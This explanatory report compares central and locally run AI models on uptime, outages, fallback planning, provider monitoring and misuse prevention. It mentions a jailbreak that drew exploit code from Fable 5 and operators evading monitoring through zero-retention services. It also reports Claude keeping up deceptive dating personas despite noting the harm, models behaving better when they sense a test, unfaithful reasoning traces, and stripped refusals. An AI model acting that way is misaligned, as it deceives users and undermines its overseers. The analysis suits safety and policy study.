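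Newer figures come from the providers' own status pages, which usually cover the previous 90 days. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.91 percent uptime for ChatGPT between December 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic did much worse that spring. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put the Claude API at about 99.05 percent, or roughly 20 hours of disruption in 90 days, and called that substandard for business use. Anthropic (2026) reported 98.82 percent for the claude.ai chatbot on 10 June and 99.36 percent on 26 August. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* has the latest figures for both companies, from 4 September.

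| 90 days to | ChatGPT | OpenAI APIs | claude.ai | Claude API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 (approximately) | 99.91% | 99.99% | – | – |
| Late April 2026 | – | – | – | 99.05% |
| 10 June 2026 | – | – | 98.82% | 99.17% |
| 26 August 2026 | – | – | 99.36% | 99.46% |
| 4 September 2026 | 99.64% | 99.94% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

Notebookcheck converts the September figures into just under eight hours of lost service for ChatGPT and about 13 hours for claude.ai. Both companies warn that the percentages are averages over all models and subscription levels, so a particular customer may have had more or less downtime. Both companies' APIs were more reliable than their chatbots, which matters to an organisation choosing between the two.

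On 16 November another incident affected claude.ai, the API and two other products for 73 minutes, according to Anthropic (2026). A few days earlier, Claude's connection to users' mail and calendars had failed for about a day because of a fault at Microsoft. A local model would not have helped with that failure, since the mail was on Microsoft's servers.

### What user reports can and cannot show

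Ookla's study suggests a much steeper decline than the status pages do. It uses US reports to Downdetector, a website for complaints about online services. Ookla's analyst, Luke Kehoe, counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six such days in total in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

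Part of that rise must come from growth in the number of users. nocode.tech's *User-reported AI disruptions surged 85% in a year* uses a median for the entire period from January 2025 to April 2026, so a service whose audience multiplied during those months would pass the threshold more often towards the end, even if it failed no more often. Claude was growing quickly, and it averaged 2,830 reports a day in March 2026, three times its February level.

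The number of reports is also a poor measure of how severe an outage is. On 3 September 2026, US reports peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT and about 1,400 for Claude, yet Claude's incident lasted longer. People may also file reports because they have reached a usage limit or have a slow connection. Still, Anthropic's published figures for spring 2026 are poor enough to confirm that Claude had become less reliable. Ookla's counts are good evidence of that decline, but they are unsuitable for calculating downtime.

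### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

On Thursday 3 September, three of the largest AI services failed within two hours of each other. The times below are in UTC, and those for Claude and ChatGPT are from Notebookcheck, which copied them from the companies' incident logs. For Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the start time, and *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) gives the duration.

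| Service | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (several models) | 13:26 | 16:16 | 2 h 50 min |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | 3 h 37 min |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:58 | 16:55 | 1 h 57 min |

By these times, all three services had problems simultaneously for 78 minutes, from 14:58 to 16:16. Ticong got 93 minutes by using an earlier start for OpenAI's problems, 14:43. Some users may have had trouble for less time, because OpenAI had installed a fix and was monitoring the recovery by 15:50, according to a copy of its log in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Google reported no Gemini outage, though about 500 users complained about Gemini on Downdetector.

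At least two of the failures probably had a common cause. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI blamed Grok's failure on an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic, one of those partners, had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to Musk's group, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other. But Anthropic mentioned only infrastructure problems, and none of the companies publicly linked the incidents.

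OpenAI's failure is harder to explain. A spokesperson called it "a routing error". Some users on X suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The delay of an hour and a half fits that explanation, but nothing else supports it. Others blamed Azure, which has no entry for that day in its public history of major incidents.

A customer who subscribed to both Claude and Grok may have been relying on the same data center for both, although the services seemed independent. Notebookcheck points out that outsiders can hardly tell which providers share infrastructure, and recommends running a model on the user's own hardware instead of buying a second subscription.

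### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive computer security work.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a US government export-control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling the models for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

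The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic complied but objected that the jailbreak was narrow and posed no unusual danger. In its tests, weaker models such as its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. It argued that applying this standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a law set out a transparent and fair process.

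Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that opinion in the United States was divided. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish". Peter Girnus, a security researcher, replied in effect that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect the government to believe it.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, made up of over 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July with a new filter. The filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also rejects more harmless requests during routine coding.

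Politicians abroad treated the episode as proof that Washington could switch off their AI. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports the British MP Al Carns's complaint that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The Finnish MEP Aura Salla objected to building European technology on access that a foreign government can end overnight. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German MEP, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore.

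Most of these proposals would move central hosting to Europe. That protects users against an order from the American government but leaves them dependent on a network and on whichever government controls the new data centres. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, preferred smaller and more efficient models, an approach closer to running models locally.

The practical loss to ordinary customers was probably modest. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few people could have rebuilt their work around it. Opus 4.8 was also very likely a better substitute than any model a customer could run on a laptop. A local copy would have made a real difference only if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, or those of every American provider. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan,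 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so an order covering every American provider is plausible.

Even switching to Opus 4.8 took some work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every tool that might still be calling the suspended models and to check whether their contracts, data rules and validation procedures allowed the substitute. A hospital that planned to fall back on a local model would have to make the same checks, preferably before an outage.

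Published availability figures evidently exclude the suspension. Anthropic reported 99.36 percent availability for claude.ai over the 90 days to 26 August, a period that includes the whole suspension. Fable 5 was unavailable for at least 18 of those days, which alone would bring its availability down to 80 percent or less. A buyer who compares providers by their status pages is therefore comparing only technical faults.

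### What a fallback saves in a year

A fallback is the model, person or procedure that takes over when the usual model is unavailable. At 99.5 percent availability, a service is down for 0.005 × 8,760 = 43.8 hours a year. A fallback recovers some of that time, depending on the chance that it starts when needed and the share of the work it can do:

hours still lost = hours down × (1 − chance of starting × share of work)

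Suppose a local model fails to start 10 percent of the time and can do 80 percent of the work. Then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28 percent of the loss remains, or about 12.3 hours. The local model saves 31.5 hours and gives the user the equivalent of 99.86 percent availability.

Both inputs are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them:

| Chance of starting | Share of work | Hours still lost in a year |
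|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 12.3 |
| 99% | 80% | 9.1 |
| 50% | 80% | 26.3 |
| 90% | 95% | 6.4 |
| 90% | 40% | 28.0 |

A 10 percent failure rate is about ten times that of a well-maintained diesel generator, but it doesn't seem pessimistic for software that nobody has opened in months. The password may have expired, an update may have broken something, or the only person who knows how to start it may be on holiday.

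The formula also assumes that people switch to the local model at once. If the average outage lasts three hours, 43.8 hours of outages a year means about 15 of them. If staff take 15 minutes each time to notice the problem and switch, they lose another 2.6 hours a year. During a 20-minute outage, many will sensibly wait instead of switching.

Long interruptions can change the answer more than any of this. The June suspension lasted at least 18 days, or 432 hours. If an interruption of that length took away all of a user's central models once in ten years, it would add an average of 43 hours of lost service a year, as much as all the ordinary outages together. Nobody can estimate that frequency from a single, milder case. But for anyone who thinks it plausible, a local copy is worth roughly twice as much as it would be for ordinary outages alone, and the added benefit would come in a single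 stretch of more than two weeks, when it might matter a great deal.

### When two providers fail together

Two central providers look like excellent protection on paper. At 99.64 percent for ChatGPT and 99.4 percent for claude.ai, independent failures would put both out of action at once for only

0.0036 × 0.006 × 525,600 minutes ≈ 11 minutes a year

On 3 September their logged incidents overlapped for 78 minutes, about seven years' worth in one day.

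One overlap does not prove that the failures were connected. If every outage lasted two hours, those percentages would mean about 16 outages a year for ChatGPT and 26 for Claude. A ChatGPT outage would then overlap with a Claude outage by chance about once in five years, for an hour on average. Chance is a weaker explanation for 3 September because Grok failed too, and Anthropic rents computing from Grok's owner.

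Chu and colleagues found no correlation between providers in their data and suggested that users could back up one with another. Their counts are less reassuring, because ChatGPT had an outage on 11 percent of all days but on 24 percent of the days when Claude had one (seven of 29). Seven days are too few to show whether the outages are related, and some overlap is likely because both companies have more trouble on weekdays.

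If ChatGPT's and Claude's outages were independent, both would be down at once for about 11 minutes a year. Even a small shared cause would make that estimate far too low. ChatGPT's 0.36 percent downtime comes to about 1,890 minutes a year. If just 5 percent of it came from events that also took down Claude, those events alone would leave both down for about 95 minutes a year.

A local model keeps running through most events that disable two providers at once, because it doesn't use their data centres, their cloud companies or the network. It can therefore be a more useful fallback than a stronger model from a second provider, an advantage that benchmark scores don't capture.

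### How much of the work a local model can do

The 80 percent in the calculation can be checked against *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025), which tested more than 20 models small enough for personal hardware on a million real chat and reasoning queries. Local models could accurately answer 88.7 percent of the queries, though success varied by subject. The paper's measure of how many queries local models could cover rose from 23.2 percent in 2023 to 71.3 percent in 2025. Using 71.3 percent in the formula leaves 15.7 of the 43.8 hours, and using 88.7 percent leaves 8.8.

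So 80 percent is reasonable for the single questions with single answers that they tested. An agent's task has many steps, and one bad step can spoil the rest. If a model got each step right 88.7 percent of the time and never corrected itself, it would finish a ten-step task without a mistake only 30 percent of the time (0.887 to the tenth power). That figure is an illustration, because real agents notice some of their errors and many steps are easier than the average query. Still, a local model will succeed less often on long tasks than on single questions, and local hardware also runs long tasks slowly.

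Emergencies differ from the test in other ways. People ask less typical questions because they are dealing with something unusual. A whole department may also use one machine at once and slow it down for everyone. Without a network, the model can't look anything up.

The share of queries also weights every query equally. A company whose staff ask 90 easy questions and ten hard ones may get most of its benefit from the ten. During an outage, a user does not know in advance which answers will be among the 11 percent that fail. For planning, a share measured on the organisation's own work is much more useful than any published average.

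### Impact tolerance and Shelby's tiers

Hours lost per year is a poor guide when one long outage does more harm than many short ones. British financial regulators require firms to decide the longest or worst disruption they can bear to each important service. Firms must then show that they could stay within this limit, called an impact tolerance, in a severe but plausible crisis.

Whether a fallback is worth having depends partly on how long an organisation can manage without the model. In the data from Chu and colleagues, OpenAI resolved about 74 percent of its incidents within three hours, and Anthropic resolved 83 percent. A ward that can write discharge summaries by hand for half a day hardly needs a backup for those. It needs one for the 8 or 9 percent of incidents that lasted more than ten hours, and for a cut-off like the one in June. A pharmacy that checks every prescription with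 a model, and can't check them fast enough without it, might manage for only ten minutes.

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, extends this approach to AI. Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues that existing rules on AI mostly ask whether a system is safe and fair, which tells a firm nothing about what happens when the system disappears. He sorts each use of AI by two properties. Criticality is how badly its loss would damage an important service. Substitutability is how easily the firm could carry on without it, and it has three levels:

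- **Substitutable:** the firm can adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and time.
- **Degradable:** the service can continue in a reduced form, for example with staff doing the work by hand.
- **Irreducible:** no workable fallback exists, so the service stops when the AI does.

Together these give four tiers:

| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
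| 1 | High | Irreducible | Seek assurances from the provider, plan an exit, inform the board and work to create a substitute |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it, and watch in case it becomes critical |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

In one of his examples, a bank replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. The model is in Tier 2 as long as the bank keeps the old rules in working order, and moves to Tier 1 if the bank deletes them, even though the model itself hasn't changed. In another, a customer-service chatbot starts in Tier 2 because the firm still has a staffed call centre, and drifts towards Tier 1 as managers cut the staff who would have to take over.

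A local model can move a critical use from Tier 1 to Tier 2 only if it works in practice. Shelby's central claim is that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". People need the time and skill to use it, and enough practice to keep that skill. An untested local model might have a 50 percent chance of starting when its owner has written down 90 percent. In the calculation above, that difference raises the expected loss from 12.3 to 26.3 hours.

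Shelby wants the tolerance to cover wrong answers as well as missing ones. A model's answers can get worse while it continues to respond promptly, perhaps because the provider has altered it, and a monitor that only checks whether the service responds won't detect this. A local copy has a modest advantage here. Its weights stay the same until the owner replaces them, and the owner can run the same test cases every month to see whether the rest of the system has changed. The copy can still become less accurate as the questions change, for example when a hospital adopts a drug that was not in the model's training data.

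The tiers are a way of sorting decisions, and Shelby illustrates them with stylised examples rather than data from firms that have used them. He doesn't say how many hours of effort separate "substitutable" from "degradable", so two managers could easily put the same chatbot in different tiers. The framework is still useful because anyone applying it has to name the fallback and check whether it exists.

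### What a local copy does not survive

A local model needs electricity where the user is. Data centres have large backup supplies, but a workstation without a battery or generator circuit stops as soon as the building loses power. A laptop with a 100 watt-hour battery that draws 80 watts while generating text lasts an hour and a quarter. A storm that cuts both power and internet can therefore cut off the central model and the local one at once. A hospital that relies on its local server during a blackout has to include that server in the loads its generator powers.

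Hardware can also fail. A provider can move requests away from a faulty machine without its users noticing, but someone whose only graphics card breaks has no model until they replace it, which may be slow and expensive while memory is scarce. Weights are easy to copy, so a second machine that can run them solves this. It should be in another room or building, because the owner could lose both machines to a fire, a burst pipe or theft.

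Extra copies of a model do not protect against a fault in the model itself. If a popular open model gives the wrong dose for some drug, or obeys a hidden instruction in a document, every copy does the same, including the one on a spare server. Shelby compares heavy reliance on a few models to a monoculture, in which one disease can ruin the whole crop. He is writing about central providers, but thousands of hospitals that had each downloaded the same weights would face the same risk, and no provider could repair all their copies at once. A second local model from a different developer gives some protection, though developers train on much of the same text, so their models can share mistakes.

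## What happens to monitoring when there is no host

If a popular open model gives the wrong dose for a drug, the error can't be corrected until someone notices it. A central provider can look for a pattern across its answers to all its customers. A hospital running its own copy can check only its own answers, and the developer who published the weights sees none. Misuse is even harder to detect from outside because the person responsible has reason to hide it.

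### One request through a central service

Suppose a hospital's software sends a patient's notes to a central model and asks for a discharge summary. The request carries a key that identifies the hospital's account, so the host knows which customer is asking, though usually not which doctor. The host also receives the time, the network address and the full text of the notes.

Before answering, the model may write out its intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace. It may also call a tool, for example to check whether two drugs interact. The hospital's software runs the check and returns the result to the model, so the host sees both the request and the result. At the end, the host also has the summary and a token count.

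*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 mechanisms for governing a model in use: six for monitoring, seven for verification (checking that the records are true) and seven for enforcement. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, compared the list with what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer. All four count the tokens in each request and link the request to an account. Their location records are weaker because they show where a request entered the service and where the host sent it, but not which physical machine answered it.

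Anthropic and Google also attach a cryptographic signature to their models' reasoning. When a customer's software sends that reasoning back with the next request, the host can check that nobody has altered it.

### How records become a finding

Hosts screen requests and answers with classifiers, usually smaller models that score a text for one kind of harm, such as fraud or weapons work. A single flag is weak evidence of harm, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags 99 percent of harmful requests and 0.1 percent of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it flags 99 harmful and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 percent of the requests it flags are harmful.

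Counting alarms by account is much more informative. If false alarms occur at random, a harmless account that sends 100 requests has about a one in 14 million chance of setting off five or more alarms. An account with ten harmful requests among its 100 will almost certainly set off at least five.

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster around certain kinds of legitimate work. A vaccine researcher may set off a biology classifier all day, so human investigators have to read the records and decide whether the use is harmful. They also look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment method, network address or identical instruction, and compare the generated text with what appears in public. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user connected to the Russian propaganda network Rybar who generated seven posts with one prompt. Investigators found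 six of them on X, each under a different account.

People who run influence operations reveal what they are doing when they use the model for office work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and asked for comments in the voices of ordinary Americans. The users also uploaded work reports that set out their aims and their methods for avoiding detection by Facebook. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports on an investigation that started from social media posts and led to a sham research institute with a website full of copied academic work.

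Stored records also let investigators search past activity. For *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Two campaigns that single requests would not have revealed

A Chinese app studio used Claude to write messages as fake members of more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 500 each. The studio also hired real people for video calls, with about one real profile for every three artificial ones.

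The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app. A single conversation would have looked like flirtation, because no exchange showed the deception or the charges. The number of personas and the accounts behind them showed that the business was deceptive.

The second campaign was a case of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to people affiliated with Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The requests carried the same added instruction, which told Claude to write out its reasoning before its answer. One user might try that independently, but thousands of accounts sending the same wording point to a common operator. The volume per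 account was weaker evidence, because a busy coding agent could also produce about 850 exchanges a day.

These are a provider's accounts of its own logs, which outsiders can't check, and Anthropic competes with Alibaba. They also cover only the misuse the company caught, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of misuse a central host detects.

### Watching the model as well as its users

The same records also help find problems in the model's own behaviour, which is a separate task from looking for customers who misuse it. A model can give wrong answers, mislead a user or try to use a tool without permission, even when nobody has asked it to.

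In the case of the dating apps, the studio was deceiving its users, but Claude was also at fault. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning trace and still answered in character, including to some users who had just disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Banning the studio deals with the customer but doesn't correct Claude's failure to stop, and Anthropic had evidence of that failure only because it could read the traces.

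A central host is well placed to find rare faults. Suppose a model makes a particular dosing error once in 100,000 requests. A hospital that sends 200 requests a day would see the error about once in 500 days and would probably attribute it to chance. A provider that handles ten million similar requests a day would see about 100 examples daily. The provider would still need a way to tell wrong doses from right ones, since they look alike in a log.

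Reasoning traces help with monitoring but can mislead, and Ansari points to research showing that a model's written reasoning sometimes fails to reflect how it reached its answer. Recent models can also recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual. Records of ordinary use are therefore more valuable, because they show what a model does when it has no special reason to suspect a test. The developer of an open-weight model can run as many tests as it likes before release, but it never gets those records from local copies.

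### What central monitoring misses

Hosts delete their monitoring records after a set period. According to Ansari, citing documentation from May 2026, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models, including recent Claude models that it hosts. Under a 30-day limit, an investigator who noticed a campaign in its tenth week could read the logs for less than half of it.

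For some customers, under terms known as zero data retention, the host stores no record of their use. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where the company doesn't sell its models. The platform disguised the researchers' location and used a zero-retention service to hide the content of their requests.

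The platform's developers had been less careful. They built it with Claude through accounts outside the zero-retention arrangement, and in those accounts they referred to the researchers as customers. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator was back within days, and the researchers kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention. The classifier worked, but the investigation depended on the developers' mistake.

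The platform also sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic could see the start of a piece of work but not its continuation. In the dating case, one company's model wrote the personas' messages, another suggested replies for the hired workers, and a third made the pictures. Each provider held part of the evidence, and no one could put it together until Anthropic shared its findings with the others.

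An account may not belong to the person using it, either. In another of the company's cases, criminals stole an API key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Much of an operation may also involve no AI. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian-run research centre in Latin America whose local employees produced much of its material themselves and apparently did not know whom they were working for.

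The largest gap in monitoring is local use, and some of the best evidence about it comes from a hosted service's logs. In October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

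Other reports from this user described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI's investigators found hashtags and cartoons online that matched the report on Takaichi, though hardly anyone had viewed them. The investigators could not see any requests to the local models, and knew about those models only because the user had asked for help with the reports.

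### What passes to the owner of a local machine

When a model moves from a host to a local machine, most of the monitoring and verification mechanisms remain technically possible, but who can use them changes. The table covers the 13 mechanisms on Ansari's list, with related ones combined.

| Mechanism | With a central host | On a local machine |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens, including reasoning and reused text | Host, for every customer | Owner, if the software keeps the counts |
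| Linking requests to an identified account | Host | Lost to outsiders; an organisation can make its staff log in |
| Recording the region | Host | Owner |
| Recording which parts of a model each request activates | No host offers this to customers | Owner, with suitable software |
| Measuring energy per request | No host offers this | Owner, with a power meter |
| Signing tool calls and reasoning | Anthropic and Google | Lost, because no outside party holds the key |
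| Proving which model produced an answer | No host offers this through its model service | Needs special hardware |
| Reporting the results of capability tests | Developer or host | Survives for the published weights, but not for altered copies |
| Logging the documents a model consulted | Host | Owner |
| Reading the reasoning trace | Host; customers often get only a summary | Owner, in full |

A well-run hospital with a local model can keep logs for years instead of 30 days, record which doctor asked what, and read complete reasoning traces. It might monitor its own staff better this way than under a zero-retention contract.

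The hospital can no longer compare its records with everybody else's, so it can't see that the same dosing error has turned up in four other cities, or that a suspicious user was active elsewhere last week. Outsiders lose more. Ansari concludes that a model on a private computer with no network supervisor has "no shared monitoring substrate at all". If the owner is the one misusing the model, every entry marked "owner" in the table is worthless to an outsider.

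Capability tests are the kind of monitoring least affected by the loss of a host, because anyone can download the published weights and test them. Ansari rates these tests as adequate even against someone who retrains a model, since the results would differ from the original's. But nobody can require a test on a private machine, and Ansari marks his rating for reconsideration because such a person could decline to run the test or submit a different model.

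His other ratings show how much central monitoring depends on the operator's cooperation. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against an unskilled user of a central service, but none is adequate against a state that runs its own servers, and 17 fail outright against such a state. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, although a second person rated seven of the mechanisms for readiness and gave five of them the same rating.

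Ansari treats self-hosting mainly as something a powerful state does, and leaves consumer machines out of the ratings. Yet most of the mechanisms fail against the state because it works outside the host's platform, and anybody with downloaded weights and a graphics card can also work outside it. Private users will have weaker models than the state, but they are equally hard to monitor.

### What an internet scan can find

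Outsiders can see some local models because their owners leave them open to the internet. Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own hardware. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, researchers at the security company SentinelOne worked with Censys, which maps internet-connected devices. They repeatedly scanned the internet for machines running Ollama that answered requests, and recorded the models and functions each one offered.

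Over 293 days, researchers made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 machines in 130 countries. About 30 percent of the machines were in China and just over 20 percent in the United States, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. Most machines appeared intermittently, and some 36 percent appeared only once. A core of about 23,000, or 13 percent, produced nearly 76 percent of the observations.

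Just over 48 percent of the machines advertised tool calling, which lets a model operate other software. SentinelLABS considers tool calling without a password the most serious risk in the study, because a stranger could get the model to act on its owner's files. The figure probably overstates the danger, because advertising tool calling means only that the model can issue commands, and its owner may not have connected it to any other software.

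The models varied much less than their locations. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three families by every measure the researchers tried. One compression format was present on 48 percent of machines, so a flaw in it could affect tens of thousands of exposed machines at once, with no host in a position to notice. At least 201 machines ran standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. The true number may be higher because the scan could read only some of the instructions.

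The researchers often could not identify the owners of even the publicly visible machines. Depending on the method, they could not classify 16 to 19 percent of the machines by type of network. Many others were on home broadband, where an outsider has the machine's network address but no contract with the owner and no authority over the machine.

The study covers only machines exposed to the internet. It excludes laptops with Ollama's default setting, hospital servers behind firewalls, and machines run by criminals who took ordinary care. Because the 175,108 machines in the sample were all left open, carelessly or deliberately, researchers cannot use them to estimate how many people run models locally or what share of local models have tools. The scan also recorded what the machines offered, but not what anyone asked them.

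An exposed machine may have even less monitoring than a private one, because strangers can use it without the owner's knowledge. According to SecurityWeek, a separate investigation by Pillar Security found that somebody had hijacked more than 30 models and was making money from them.

### The case against being watched

Central monitoring lets strangers read what users write to a model, and most users have done nothing wrong. Lawyers have a particular reason to avoid it. Sokhansanj warns that a provider's logs of prompts and answers could expose confidential work for a client, or even cause the client to lose legal privilege, the right to keep such communications out of court. In medicine, researchers have used local models to remove patients' identities from radiology reports. Using a hosted model would partly defeat the purpose, because the patients' names would first have to be sent to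 another company.

Ansari argues that inspecting individual requests is closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unclear whether privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR allow as much inspection as effective enforcement would need.

Users may not know which company is reading their requests. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed its customers the answers as if they came from its own Kimi model. One engineer's requests contained working passwords for several large Chinese companies. Another user, probably connected to the Chinese military, had uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to check whether one person was behaving abnormally. Neither Moonshot nor Anthropic would have received this data if the two users had run Kimi's published weights on their own machines.

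The camera case shows the power that comes with a central position. Anthropic presents it as a benefit that providers will keep gaining insight into threats "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack", and where biological weapons are concerned it may well be one. But a search that finds weapons researchers can also find journalists' sources or political opponents. The officials in OpenAI's Chinese case, who were trying to intimidate dissidents, would have found a provider's logs very useful. Sokhansanj lists protection from this kind of surveillance, by companies as well as states, as one of the main benefits of local models.

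The privacy argument is strongest for sensitive work that gives little opportunity for harm, such as most legal drafting and discharge summaries. It is weaker for advanced biology, where the sensitive text may itself be dangerous. A provider could partly address the objection by keeping less data, but the chikungunya case shows how quickly that limits an investigation.

Open weights also allow a kind of monitoring that no large host offers customers through its model service. While a model writes, it produces millions of intermediate numbers, called activations, and anyone who holds the weights can record them. Ansari cites LatentAudit, a research method that uses activations to check in real time whether an answer is faithful. If a university finds a fault this way in an open model, every unaltered copy has the same fault, including copies on machines that outsiders can't observe.

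## What happens to misuse prevention

A provider whose records show that a user is committing fraud can refuse the next request or close the account. Nobody can do either to someone who runs a downloaded model, so any protection that remains has to be in the model's weights.

### Six layers of protection

Providers first limit what the model learns. A developer can leave detailed work on dangerous viruses out of the training data, so that every copy of the model lacks that knowledge, whether it runs centrally or locally. A careless user can't recover it by accident. A determined individual would have to find the missing material and give it to the model. A state could easily do the same or train its own model.

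After the main training, developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it for declining them. A downloaded copy still refuses, but anyone who controls the weights can remove the refusals, and people share the altered copies. On a local machine, refusals mostly stop people acting on impulse, such as a student who asks for a phishing email as a joke.

Even when a model's safeguards have not been removed, its refusals can depend on how a request is worded. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about computer attacks, but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without an openly malicious purpose.

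Providers also put filters around the model. These are classifiers like those used for monitoring, but they block a request or answer instead of flagging it. A provider can change them at any time. For example, Anthropic added one to Fable 5 within three weeks of the government's order in June. Some developers publish filters alongside open weights, but users can trivially disable them, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI still thinks these filters are useful against accidents and unsophisticated users, and for businesses that build products on open models.

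Identity checks let a provider offer a capability to some people and withhold it from others. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Published weights give everyone the same capability. A developer could check people before they download a model, but a single dishonest customer could pass on a copy.

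Local models also have no rate limits. Only the speed of the hardware limits their output, and that is a weak limit for some kinds of misuse. The Chinese dating-app studio sent about 169,000 messages a day through Claude. The best small desktop in Voltgrid News' tests produced 40 tokens a second in total, or about 34,600 messages a day at 100 tokens each. Five such machines could therefore have matched the studio's output, ignoring the time needed to read each conversation.

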